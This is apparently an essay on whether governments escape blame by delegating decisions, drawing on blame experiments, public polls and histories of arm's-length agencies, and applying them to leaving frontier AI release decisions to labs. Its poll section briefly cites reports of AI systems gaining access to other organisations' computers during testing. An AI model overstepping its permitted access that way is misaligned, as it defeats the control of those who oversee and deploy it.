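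In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerized die, which chose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. Dictators then retained 64 per cent of the punishment. Delegating to the die reduced their punishment somewhat, but much less than delegating to a person whom the receivers could punish instead.

### Delegates with no power to change the outcome

A dictator who delegated in the Zurich experiment could always claim to have hoped that the delegate would be fair. Oexl and Grossman removed that excuse in an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The 236 participants played a similar game for $20, but a delegate could choose only between two unfair splits. Both gave $9 each to the dictator and the delegate, $2 to one receiver and nothing to the other, so the delegate decided only which receiver got the $2. Everyone in the group knew that a dictator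 who delegated had guaranteed an unfair result.

Dictators still lost less when they delegated. Receivers took an average of $2.58 from dictators who chose an unfair split themselves and $1.92, about 74 per cent as much, from those who delegated. The average deduction from the delegate rose from $0.95 to $1.72. Bartling and Fischbacher's formula can't explain this increase, since the delegate did nothing to make an unfair split more likely.

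In a smaller version of the experiment, the delegate only pressed a button that started a random draw between the two splits. Dictators retained a similar share, about 76 per cent, but the deduction from the delegate rose only from $1.06 to $1.20, which could easily be chance. People seem to blame a delegate for making a choice, even when no available choice would have prevented the harm.

The difference between 31 per cent in Zurich and 74 per cent in Santa Barbara suggests that a delegator's protection from blame comes mostly from the delegate's freedom to do the right thing. This is tentative, because the two experiments used different participants in different countries. If it is right, a government that leaves release decisions to a lab that everybody expects to release whatever it builds should expect less protection, because it is closer to Oexl's dictator than to Bartling and Fischbacher's.

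Oexl also asked 12 of the dictators how much punishment they expected. On average, they expected delegating to cut it from $3.04 to $1.42, leaving 47 per cent of the punishment. They were too optimistic, though 12 people is a very small sample.

Expecting protection didn't make them delegate, either. Only 15 of the 40 dictators in the main version delegated, and 13 chose an unfair split themselves, although delegating would have earned them more. Among the dictators who stated their expectations, the two who chose an unfair split themselves thought delegating would have saved them $4.50, while the six who delegated expected it to save them only $1.25. Oexl suggests that handing one's dirty work to somebody else may feel wrong. If some officials feel the same way, they won't delegate just to escape blame.

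Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objected that games like these might not measure blame. A receiver who takes money from a richer player may just want to even out their incomes, without thinking that the player did anything wrong. Hill instead wrote short stories in which a legislature delegates a policy to an agency, and asked participants how blameworthy the legislature and the agency were. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less when it had acted through an agency, even if the agency had no power to change the result. Asking about blame directly answers Hill's objection, and the stories are much closer than the games to the way governments behave.

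### Potholes in Normaltown

Voters usually know that politicians who delegate still have some duties, such as setting the budget. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues tested whether delegation helps politicians avoid blame in this more ordinary situation. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in Normaltown, where elected politicians used taxes to maintain the streets, and showed them photographs of badly damaged roads. They then split the participants into four groups of 250. One group read that the politicians managed the work from day to day, another that a unit inside the local government managed it, and a third that a private company managed it under contract. The last group wasn't told who managed it.

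Everyone then rated how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100. The average was 80.6 when the politicians managed the work themselves. It was 4.2 points lower with the internal unit, a statistically significant reduction, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 7.8 points. It was 2.7 points lower with the private company, which was not significant. The two reductions didn't differ significantly from each other, so they don't show that a public unit protects politicians better than a company does.

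The group that knew nothing about the management blamed the politicians least, at 75.4. So the internal unit seems to protect politicians only when they are compared with politicians known to run the service themselves, and it gave them no advantage over saying nothing. James and colleagues warn that mayors who publicly take charge of a service are likely to suffer more if it then fails.

These effects are much smaller than those in the games, partly because James and colleagues asked people about politicians' blame for the road budget and standards, as well as for the state of the roads and the way the service was organized. Handing over the day-to-day work wouldn't normally relieve a politician of responsibility for the budget. Similarly, a legislature that lets labs test their own models but still makes the law on AI can expect voters to hold it responsible for that law.

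*A Cross-Cultural Replication of "Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure"* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, in a Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private company did reduce blame. The replication had three times as many participants as the original, so it deserves more weight on this point. It also found that delegation generally shifted less blame in East Asia. In *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, Lee and Kim (2024) surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and found that they blamed public bodies less for a failed service when a public-private partnership had delivered it. Politicians can probably shift some blame to a private company, but how much seems to depend on the place.

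The table gives retained blame for the experiments that measured it both with and without delegation.

| Experiment | Who received the decision | Blame after deciding directly | Blame after delegating | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher, ten rounds | A person free to be fair | 3.43 points | 0.86 points | 25% |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, one round | A person free to be fair | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 31% |
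| Bartling and Fischbacher, die | A computerized die | 4.64 points | 2.98 points | 64% |
| Oexl, main version | A person with only unfair options | $2.58 | $1.92 | 74% |
| Oexl, random draw | A person who starts a draw | $2.17 | $1.64 | 76% |
| James and colleagues | A unit inside local government | 80.6 out of 100 | 76.4 | 95% |
| James and colleagues | A private company | 80.6 out of 100 | 77.9 (not significant) | 97% |

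The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since taking away someone's money differs from moving a slider on a screen. But the choice of estimate affects whether delegating benefits the official in the earlier calculation, who gained only by retaining less than 75 per cent of the blame. If the official retained the same share as the Zurich dictators, delegating would be clearly better. With the Santa Barbara dictators' share, it would make almost no difference, and with the Normaltown politicians' share, the official would do better to keep the decision.

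### What officials expect from delegating

Officials act on their beliefs about voters, which may be wrong. Dynes and Fox (2020), in *Delay, Delegation, and Obfuscation*, surveyed about 5,400 elected municipal officials across the United States. Most read about a councillor, Mr Jones, who is three months from an election and has to deal with a plan to turn a green space into shops. He can have the council vote on the plan before the election. In some versions his alternative is to pass the decision to the zoning commission, and in others it is to postpone the decision until after the election.

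When Mr Jones's constituents were split 51 to 49, about 66 per cent of the officials chose delegating or delaying over an open vote. When the split was 80 to 20, which made one side clearly safer to please, 59 per cent still did. The answers were nearly the same whether Dynes and Fox asked what would best help Mr Jones win or what he would probably do.

The difference of 7.5 percentage points is good evidence that officials delegate more when every option will anger a lot of voters, but it is small compared with the 59 per cent who would avoid the vote anyway. Some of those officials come from towns where the zoning commission always handles such plans, and others may have thought that the commission would decide better. In a separate group of about 240 officials who read that Mr Jones had delegated, 76 per cent agreed that he did it to avoid taking a stand and 66 per cent agreed that he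 did it because of the commission's experience, so many must have believed both.

Dynes and Fox asked another group of about 450 officials about their colleagues. Of these, 49 per cent said they had seen colleagues try to hand a decision to another person or body to avoid blame, and 63 per cent had seen them refer a decision for further study for the same reason. Officials may be too quick to attribute this motive to their colleagues, but few outsiders are better placed to judge.

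The officials also estimated how a voter who wanted to keep the green space would react, on a scale from −10 to 10. They expected the voter's support to change by −5.0 if Mr Jones voted openly for the shops, and by −2.5 if he delegated the decision and the commission approved them. If he voted openly to save the green space, they expected support to rise by 4.9, but by only 0.8 if he delegated and the commission saved it. They therefore expected delegating to halve the blame but also to remove most of the credit.

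Dynes and Fox had predicted the opposite, that delegating would reduce credit less than it reduced blame. On the officials' own figures, delegating looks like a mistake in an evenly divided town. If supporters of the shops react the same way as supporters of the green space, an open vote lowers average support by about 0.05, because the winners' gratitude almost cancels the losers' anger, while delegating lowers it by about 0.85.

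One explanation Dynes and Fox offer is that losers are more likely than winners to find out who was responsible. Their question would miss this effect because it described a voter who already knew. If the explanation is right, an open vote brings officials less credit in practice than their figures suggest, because many winners never learn who was responsible.

This fits frontier AI quite well. Hardly anyone would thank a minister for preventing a cyberattack by blocking a model, so a minister who leaves the decision to a lab gives up very little credit. Approving a popular new medical model could earn more credit, but a minister can usually claim some of that at the launch without having judged whether the model was safe.

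### When shifting blame backfires

Delegating only the announcement of a decision seems less effective for avoiding blame than delegating the decision itself. In *Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018), a decision maker kept the decision but left the announcement to a spokesperson. When the decision was unfair, receivers punished both of them more than if the decision maker had announced it personally. A minister who makes a decision and then sends an official to explain it may therefore leave both of them worse off.

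Miller and Reeves also studied what leaders say after things have gone wrong, and found that executives won more support by accepting responsibility for a crisis than by deflecting it. This is compatible with the finding that delegation lowers blame, since a minister could hand release decisions to an agency in January and accept responsibility in June, and might benefit from both. But it does count against blaming the agency or the lab after a failure. According to the fifth prediction, officials will do this and lose little by it.

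### From small stakes to a frontier AI disaster

After a real disaster, no one can observe what voters would have thought if the minister had made the decision. Experiments approximate this comparison by presenting randomly chosen groups with the same case of damaged roads and varying only who was in charge. Their results are therefore good evidence that changing the decision maker can itself change blame, but much weaker evidence of how much blame would shift after a catastrophe.

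The punishment games may exaggerate how much blame a dictator escapes by delegating, because they limited how much punishment receivers could give. In both Zurich and Santa Barbara, a receiver had at most seven points or dollars of punishment to distribute, and many used all of it. Of the 71 receivers whose answers survive from the main Zurich version, 29 took all seven points from a dictator who chose unfairly. Anyone who wanted to punish a delegate as well had to take less from the dictator. The public has no such limit, and after an attack that killed thousands of people it could be furious with both the lab and the minister.

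The limit can't be the whole explanation. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a related game by Coffman in which an observer could punish only the dictator, and observers still punished the dictator less for acting through an intermediary. Hill's participants only gave ratings, so they had no fixed amount of blame to divide either.

The harm in the games is also deliberate. Someone makes two people poorer to get richer, whereas an official who lets a dangerous model through usually hopes that nothing will happen. Receivers in Zurich judged delegation mostly by its result. They took 1.31 points from a dictator whose delegate chose unfairly and only 0.24 from one whose delegate chose fairly, although both dictators had done the same thing. Voters who reason like this will ignore the many models that a government left to the labs without harm, and blame it only for the one that went wrong. The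 government would then have little reason to worry about its arrangements with the labs until a model caused harm.

The delegates in these experiments also can't dispute the account of what happened. Participants read a few neutral sentences about who decided, and nobody tried to persuade them that the sentences were misleading. A real lab could tell reporters that the ministry had seen the test results and raised no objection. An opposition party would look for warnings the minister had ignored, and the minister's own party would insist that nobody could have known. It is hard to say whether such an argument would leave the minister with more of the blame or less, but it would probably depend on whether a document showed that the minister had known of the danger.

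All these experiments also involve somebody who either hands over a decision or keeps it. None tests an official who could have claimed a decision and never did, which is how governments have left many frontier AI decisions to labs. The Normaltown group that knew nothing about who managed the roads blamed the politicians least, but this doesn't show how people would judge such an official, because the group hadn't heard that the politicians could have taken charge and chose not to. After an AI disaster, that is one of the first things an opposition would tell voters.

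## Experiments and surveys on blame when a machine decides

A government could also leave a risk decision to software, for example by approving every model that passes an automated test. Nobody can fire or fine software, so people angry about a failure might blame whoever relied on the software, or they might treat the failure as bad luck. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested this with 149 participants at a German university.

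Feier and colleagues gave each participant up to five minutes to work on ten logic puzzles. Participants could submit their own answers or rely on a delegate's. For 76 of them the delegate was another participant, and for the other 73 it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The researchers then picked one puzzle at random and paid a stranger a bonus if the submitted answer was right. The stranger could raise or cut the participant's pay by up to 40 units (€4), and had to state the amount in advance for each possible case.

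| Average change in the participant's pay | Own answer wrong | Delegate's answer wrong | Own answer right | Delegate's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human delegate | +7.29 | +8.26 | +20.28 | +20.94 |
| Machine delegate | +8.53 | +12.96 | +23.78 | +27.00 |

Even failures earned a reward on average, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward. Participants whose machine failed received significantly larger rewards than those who failed by themselves, but participants whose human delegate failed did not.

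Feier and colleagues conclude that machines protect delegators better than people do, but they compared each kind of delegate only with doing the work oneself. Calculated from their published figures, the machine's extra protection is about 3.5 units with a standard error of about 2.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who relied on the machine also got somewhat more when it succeeded. They got 14.0 units less for a wrong answer than for a right one, compared with 15.3 units less for participants who used their own work, so by that measure they kept 92 per cent of the blame.

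Participants didn't try to exploit the machine, either. About 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, which is not a significant difference. The best predictor of delegation was how many mistakes participants thought they had made, so most were probably just trying to get the stranger paid.

In the Zurich experiment, delegating to a computerized die protected dictators much less than delegating to a person. But the Zurich delegates had chosen to be unfair and the receivers could punish them, whereas Feier's delegates had only made mistakes and the strangers could not punish them. Perhaps delegating to a machine does little to protect someone who wants to be selfish, and slightly more to protect someone who makes an honest mistake. An official who lets a dangerous model through has usually made an honest mistake.

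### Two governments, two answers

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about public services that had discriminated against citizens. Respondents held the public body no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. By contrast, *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) studied 1,098 Chinese citizens and found that they blamed the authorities less for an administrative error if AI had made the decision or helped a human make it.

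One obvious difference is the type of harm. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, in which people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible. They thought that a human who discriminated was probably prejudiced and that an algorithm probably wasn't. These results count against the idea that people find discrimination too offensive to excuse, whoever or whatever did it. If people do reason this way about motives, a machine should provide more of an excuse for discrimination than for a clerical error, since a clerk who makes an error has no bad motive to begin with. Based on the type of harm, we would then expect a bigger reduction in blame in the Dutch study than in the Chinese one.

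Country is a better candidate, though the evidence is thin. *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports experiments in China in which people had less desire to punish discrimination by an algorithm, which they saw as lacking free will, than discrimination by a human. That fits Tao's result, but people who don't want to punish an algorithm may still blame the ministry that used it. People in East Asia also don't always shift blame more readily, since delegating to people generally shifted less blame there in the repeat of the Normaltown experiment.

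The wording of the questions may also matter. Tao and colleagues asked about blame, while Alon-Barkat and colleagues asked about responsibility. A person can think a ministry is responsible for its software without thinking it behaved badly. Asking about money also changes the answer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes earlier research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

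How people assign blame also depends on whether they have to divide a fixed amount of it. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises an experiment on cases such as racist photo-tagging, in which participants could blame the AI, its programmer, the company or the government. Some descriptions gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants blamed an AI more if it seemed to have a humanlike mind, and when they had to divide the blame, they gave the company less.

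Researchers would have to ask people in the Netherlands and China the same questions to learn whether the results differ because of the country or the wording. Until they do, the Dutch result is probably the better guide for European governments and the Chinese result for China. We can't infer much from either about blame after a disaster.

### Following or overruling an algorithm

Officials often make the final decision themselves after getting advice from an algorithm. Legal scholars have worried that this gives officials a strong reason to follow the advice, since they can blame the algorithm if the advice is bad but have to explain themselves if they overrule good advice.

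Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), ran experiments with a story about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others the judge follows or overrules advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In the first experiment, 2,765 Americans rated how much they blamed the judge.

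Respondents blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm (by about 9 per cent of the scale) or overruling it (about 6 per cent) than for deciding alone. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they rated each party separately and didn't subtract the algorithm's blame from the judge's. The effects were small, made no difference to whether people would vote for the judge, and were no longer significant in a second experiment with 1,423 people. Even so, blame never fell when a judge followed the algorithm, as it would have to for the scholars' worry to be right.

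The second experiment suggests why. Respondents who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on their own judgment, and those who said so blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis isn't very robust. Respondents with the most trust in experts also blamed a judge who overruled the algorithm about 33 per cent more than those with the least trust did. Voters who trust experts might therefore blame a minister more than other voters would for overruling a technical assessment.

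Judges may not know any of this. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where an algorithm's lenient recommendation made judges about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suspects that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. They may simply have thought the algorithm was right.

### Advisers who can share the blame

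If people want someone to share the blame, they might prefer a human adviser to a machine. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast sales for an imaginary business that made walking aids. An adviser, either a marketing expert or an AI, recommended a forecast that the researchers had deliberately made bad. Managers could adjust it, and they earned more if their final forecast was accurate. If it was off by more than 10 per cent, they would have to justify themselves to the board in writing.

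Some managers were also told that they wouldn't have to write anything, however bad the forecast, if they left the adviser's figure alone. With a human adviser, this offer reduced the average adjustment from 5.1 to 2.8 per cent. With an AI adviser, the average was 5.2 per cent without the offer and 6.0 per cent with it. So managers accepted a forecast they might otherwise have corrected only when they could shift responsibility to a person rather than an AI. The difference between the two advisers narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059), and only 56 managers received the offer.

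Managers who were more comfortable interacting with the AI were more willing to use it as cover from blame. When offered this cover, they adjusted its forecast by 4.5 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for the others. That AI was a narrow forecasting tool, and current models are much more pleasant to interact with. People also put more blame on the AI with a name and a hobby, so a talkative model may make a better scapegoat than the software in these experiments.

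In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested a version of the second prediction, that people hand over unpleasant decisions and keep pleasant ones. They asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany whether they would let an algorithm decide on dismissals or promotions. Participants were somewhat more willing to hand over dismissals, but this depended heavily on whether they had been able to test the algorithm and how much they trusted it. Their dislike of algorithms outweighed their wish to avoid blame.

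These studies suggest that people who fear blame will usually try to share it with a person or an organisation before turning to a machine. A lab is attractive in this respect because, unlike an automated judge, it has executives who can appear before a committee.

### Who built the algorithm

The Dutch respondents did hold a public body more responsible for a discriminatory algorithm that it had developed in-house than for one developed externally, so outsourcing could help a government escape some blame. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that it could therefore create gaps in accountability.

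Both of those bodies used an algorithm, so the finding doesn't show that a body can escape blame by buying an algorithm instead of letting its own staff decide. The finding is more relevant to a government that has already chosen to rely on technical tests and must decide whose to use. A ministry could hire engineers to build its own tests for dangerous capabilities, or accept the developer's tests.

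A ministry that cared only about blame might choose the developer's tests if they would spare it most of the blame, even though its own would catch more of the dangerous models. An official might hand a decision to a riskier lab for the same reason. But if using the developer's tests removed only a few per cent of the blame, as handing over the roads did in Normaltown, the ministry would do better to build its own.

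*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that people blame others less when a developer is visible. When the researchers added a developer to a story about harm involving an AI, participants' ratings of the human user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants judged the developer about as harshly whether it had ignored its safety evaluations for profit or had never run any. A minister who relies on a developer is in a similar position to that user, except that voters may expect a minister to check on developers.

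A government delegates more when it accepts a lab's judgment of its own model than when it buys software. The Dutch public bodies used the algorithm themselves, but if a government lets a lab approve its own model, voters may not see the government take any part in the decision, which could lower its blame further. But the lab profits from approval, and a government that trusts an interested party looks careless in a way that one buying ordinary software does not.

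People may blame in-house builders more because the builder could have fixed the algorithm. If so, a ministry that saw a lab's test results before release, and could have demanded changes, would lose some of its protection. That would give a ministry worried about blame a reason not to ask for the results, even though it would need them to notice a dangerous model.

A government can also lose support by relying on outsiders, even before anything goes wrong. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in Britain descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. Descriptions stressing that the AI's decisions were hard to understand or challenge, or that the government would struggle to manage without it, sharply reduced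 both. A ministry that depends on a lab's model and engineers is open to all of these complaints.

### Whom the public holds responsible

Pollsters have asked about AI companies and governments directly, but polls can't show how blame moves when the decision maker changes. The polling company YouGov asked Britons who was responsible after reports that AI systems had gained access to other organisations' computers during testing. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) covers a narrower kind of harm. In two polls, Fox News asked American voters who should be in charge. Balara reported these polls in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

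| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain | Who bears the most responsibility for incidents like these | The company that built and deployed the AI 56%, individual researchers or engineers 14%, government or regulators 8%, the breached company 7%, don't know 14% |
| Verasight, US, March 2026 | "Who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems?" (four options to rank) | The platform that carried the content: first 12%, second 32%, third 34%, fourth 21% |
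| Balara, US, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | The tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11%, nobody about 10% |
| Balara, US, May 2026 | Who should have "a great deal" of responsibility | The tech industry 54%, the federal government 51%, state governments 39% |

The British question allowed only one main culprit, so the figure of 8 per cent is less comforting for ministers than it looks. Someone who blamed the company and, nearly as much, the government would have been counted only as blaming the company. When Fox News let voters assign a great deal of responsibility to several parties, the federal government came within three points of the industry, which is inside the margin of error. The incidents behind the British poll also did most people no harm, and more people might ask what the regulator had been doing after a fatal attack.

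Most respondents to the December poll favoured leaving AI to government rather than to the companies. The states, Congress and the president were separate options and together got 61 per cent, although the industry was the most popular single answer.

In the same YouGov poll, only 24 per cent of Britons favoured industry self-regulation, while 64 per cent supported making companies legally liable for damage their AI causes and 61 per cent supported stricter regulation of testing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

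Expectations like these could make inaction politically damaging. Ortutay and Sanders also found that 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. A science teacher in Utah whom they interviewed complained that the government was "just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". It is hard to know how many others disapproved because the government was leaving decisions to the companies, since some will have been thinking about jobs, and some would disapprove of anything the president did. People may also be less angry about a failure they expected, and according to CBS News, two-thirds of Americans think that government policy probably or certainly won't make sure AI is used appropriately.

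Handing the judgment to an AI would probably also be unpopular. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, based on an August 2026 survey, reports that people are fairly comfortable with AI having some role in decisions but not with it having the final say.

Many people would prefer that someone other than politicians or developers oversee AI. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from September 2025 in which 72 per cent of Americans said independent experts should run safety tests on AI. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry most to regulate AI. A politician who gave release decisions to such experts could therefore truthfully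 say that voters wanted this. But respondents gave these answers before any such decision, and they might feel differently about both the experts and the politician if the experts approved a model that turned out to be harmful.

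## Agencies created to take unpopular decisions

Real agencies take unpopular decisions for decades, far longer than any experiment lasts, so politicians have time to find out whether an agency protects them, and voters have time to notice. Governments have used arm's-length agencies, which are public bodies that take decisions without day-to-day direction from a minister or legislature, to decide what absent fathers owe, which military bases to close, where to set interest rates and how to spend a health budget. The histories of these agencies show fairly well who took the blame. They are weaker evidence of motive, because a politician who creates an agency to escape blame has good reason to give a different explanation.

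### The Child Support Agency

Decisions about how much a separated parent must pay towards a child please hardly anyone, since one parent usually thinks the figure too high and the other too low. British courts used to make these decisions, but they couldn't keep up as more and more children were born to lone mothers. A Conservative government passed the Child Support Act in 1991, and from 1993 a new Child Support Agency calculated the payments, collected them and passed them on (Hinterleitner 2020, *Blame Games in the UK*, in *Policy Controversies and Political Blame Games*).

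Hinterleitner attributes the agency's creation to the rising caseload, not to blame avoidance. The agency ran its own operations under a ministry's supervision, but several of its worst problems came from the design of the system. The payment formula was far too complicated, and the agency had to take on cases that the courts had already settled. Because the government deducted maintenance in full from a lone parent's social security payments, many parents gained nothing by cooperating.

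Payments were late or wrong, and a backlog grew. Labour promised radical reform before it won the 1997 election, but its plan depended on a new computer system. In November 2004 the government admitted that the system couldn't be made to work. The agency's chief executive had to resign. Ministers blamed the computer company, the Conservatives who had designed the scheme, the agency, and fathers who wouldn't pay. The prime minister, Tony Blair, said he would wait for the next chief executive's recommendations. Those cost too much, so the government ordered another review. In November 2008 it replaced the agency with a Child Maintenance and Enforcement Commission, which was also a separate public body.

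Managers lost their jobs over this, but no minister did. That fits the fifth prediction, that officials will blame whoever had the power to decide and lose little by doing so. Experts had called for a complete redesign as early as 1999, so families put up with a failing system for nine more years while the government suffered almost no political damage.

But the ministers who benefited had inherited the agency from their opponents, and being able to say so protected them further. If any Conservative in 1991 did hope that the agency would take the blame, the plan mostly helped Labour.

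### Military base closures

The design of the American base-closure commissions is more revealing. By the 1980s, many members of Congress accepted that the country had more military bases than it needed. But closing one could eliminate thousands of jobs in a single district, while the savings were spread across all taxpayers, so any member whose base was at risk fought to keep it. A 1977 law made closures slow and easy to obstruct, and the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

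In 1988 a commission drew up the first list of US military bases to close, and a 1990 law set the procedure for four more lists, in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. The defense secretary proposed closures, and an appointed commission held hearings and revised the list. The president could accept or reject the list only as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted down the entire list within 45 days, which it never did.

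Members of Congress couldn't amend the list to save a particular base. They could testify for their local base, vote against the list and tell voters they had done everything possible, all without stopping the closures. Lack of expertise doesn't explain this design very well, because the Pentagon already had experts who knew which bases they wanted to close, and Congress could have taken their advice and voted on each base.

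Another possible explanation, besides fear of blame, is that members were willing to give up a base for the good of the country, but only if everyone else did the same, which a single vote on the whole list ensured. This motive is hard to separate from blame avoidance, since members mostly defended their bases because voters would have punished them otherwise. Congress still settled the main question itself by deciding that bases should close, and delegated only the choice of which ones. In frontier AI, the equivalent would be a legislature that decided how much risk was acceptable and let a commission apply that standard to particular models. Leaving both the standard and its application to developers would delegate much more.

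Each commission dissolved once it had finished, so no agency remained for politicians to attack. After 2005 the Pentagon repeatedly asked for another round of closures, and Congress refused. Some members doubted that closures saved as much as the Pentagon claimed, but the refusals also suggest that members didn't expect a commission to protect them completely from blame.

### The Federal Reserve

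The American central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), sometimes has to raise interest rates, which holds down inflation but makes borrowing more expensive and can put people out of work. *Independence and accountability* (Binder and Spindel, 2016) describes the usual explanation for leaving this decision to an independent body. Politicians would be tempted to keep rates low before an election and let inflation rise afterwards, so they put the decision out of both parties' reach.

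In Mercatus Center's *Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel on Fed History*, an interview about the pair's book *The Myth of Independence*, Binder doubts that politicians who need to win re-election would give up such a useful tool. She and Spindel instead propose a cycle of crisis, blame and reform. When the economy does badly, Congress blames the Fed and rewrites the law that governs it. Sometimes the new law gives the Fed more power, which makes it easier to blame next time. A Cato Institute review of the book counts 19 occasions between 1913 and 2010 on which Congress revisited that law. The last followed the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress attacked the Fed and then put it in charge of supervising the largest financial institutions.

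To test the idea, Binder and Spindel collected all 879 bills on the Fed's powers, structure or governance that 333 members of Congress introduced between 1947 and 2014. Members introduced more of them when unemployment was high, but inflation made no difference. The bills also tended to limit the Fed's powers in bad times, and Congress largely ignored the Fed when the economy was doing well. House Democrats who had won narrowly were more likely to sponsor such bills, as one would expect if they were worried about losing their seats.

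Legislators do use the Fed as a scapegoat, but it is less clear whether they designed it as one. The interviewer, David Beckworth, suggested to Binder that giving the Fed power to blame it later was almost too clever for Congress. She answered that the electoral incentive is always there and that members are very good at finding people to blame, which doesn't require anyone to have planned it. She also recalled William McChesney Martin, who chaired the Fed in the 1960s, telling Congress, "we're here to be blamed." But she was quoting from memory, and Martin was describing the Fed about fifty years after Congress created it. Binder and Spindel also accept that Congress may have given the Fed more power after crises simply because no other regulator had enough expertise.

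One prediction based partly on blame avoidance was wrong. Binder and Spindel had given Janet Yellen, a Fed chair chosen by President Obama, a good chance of reappointment under President Trump. Spindel cited her record, among other reasons, and argued that a president can avoid some blame by keeping a chair the other party appointed. Trump replaced Yellen with Jerome Powell, a Republican.

The Fed doesn't take all the blame for a weak economy. Binder and Spindel point out that economic conditions still affect how the parties do in elections, so politicians can lose their seats over a recession no matter who set interest rates. But they give up very little credit by leaving the decision to the Fed, because low inflation benefits no particular district and is hard for a member of Congress to boast about.

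The attacks may also have made the Fed worse at its job. Binder and Spindel conclude that it lost political support after 2008, and that this weakened the recovery and raised doubts about whether it could fight the next recession. An AI safety agency could have similar trouble if legislators attacked it after every incident, because developers might stop believing that it could enforce an unpopular decision.

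### NHS England

NHS England oversees the health service in England. Health Business' *Prime minister scraps NHS England* (2025) reports that it began work in 2013 and was meant to give the health service more autonomy. No health budget covers everything patients want, so someone has to make decisions that disappoint many people, and after 2013 ministers no longer directly controlled the body that made many of those decisions.

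Twelve years later the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that he would abolish it. In *PM remarks on the fundamental reform of the British state*, Starmer (2025) said that politicians had chosen to "hide behind a vast array of quangos", publicly funded bodies that ministers don't run directly. He called creating an agency a knee-jerk response to difficult questions and admitted that all parties had done it. The BBC described a growing sense in Downing Street that previous governments had created such bodies to avoid blame.

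A prime minister rarely says this so plainly, but Starmer was describing other people's motives, mostly his opponents' in the case of NHS England. He offered no document or testimony about why anyone had created it. He said he was abolishing it because elected politicians should control £200 billion of public money and because the country was paying for two layers of bureaucracy. Attacking an agency for shielding politicians can itself be a way to shift blame onto it, and Starmer also used the speech to hold agencies responsible for things his government hadn't managed to do. He complained, for example, that 139 new homes in Yorkshire were in doubt because a regulator hadn't been properly consulted about the danger from cricket balls.

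Still, Starmer chose to take back a responsibility he could have left with NHS England, which counts against the idea that politicians always prefer distance from hard decisions. Perhaps NHS England no longer protected ministers much from blame. In the speech, Starmer announced that waiting lists had fallen for five months in a row. A government that claims credit for shorter waiting lists will have trouble avoiding blame when they grow, so it may as well control the body responsible.

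No single disaster led to NHS England's abolition, so it is hard to say who bore the consequences of a failure. Its chief executive and medical director had already announced they were leaving, according to the BBC's *NHS England to be axed as role returns to government control*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, welcomed Starmer's statement that politicians were ultimately responsible, but warned that living up to it would take rare discipline. His government had launched several reviews since the election, and the one on social care was already an example of how tempting it is to put off a decision.

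Taking the responsibility back has been slow. The bill had its second reading in the House of Lords on 13 October 2026, nineteen months after the speech (Health Foundation, *Briefing*, 2026). By then Andy Burnham was prime minister, and the think tank had published *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* (2026). A government that wanted to take release decisions back from AI developers could face a similar delay.

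### Blame in the newspapers

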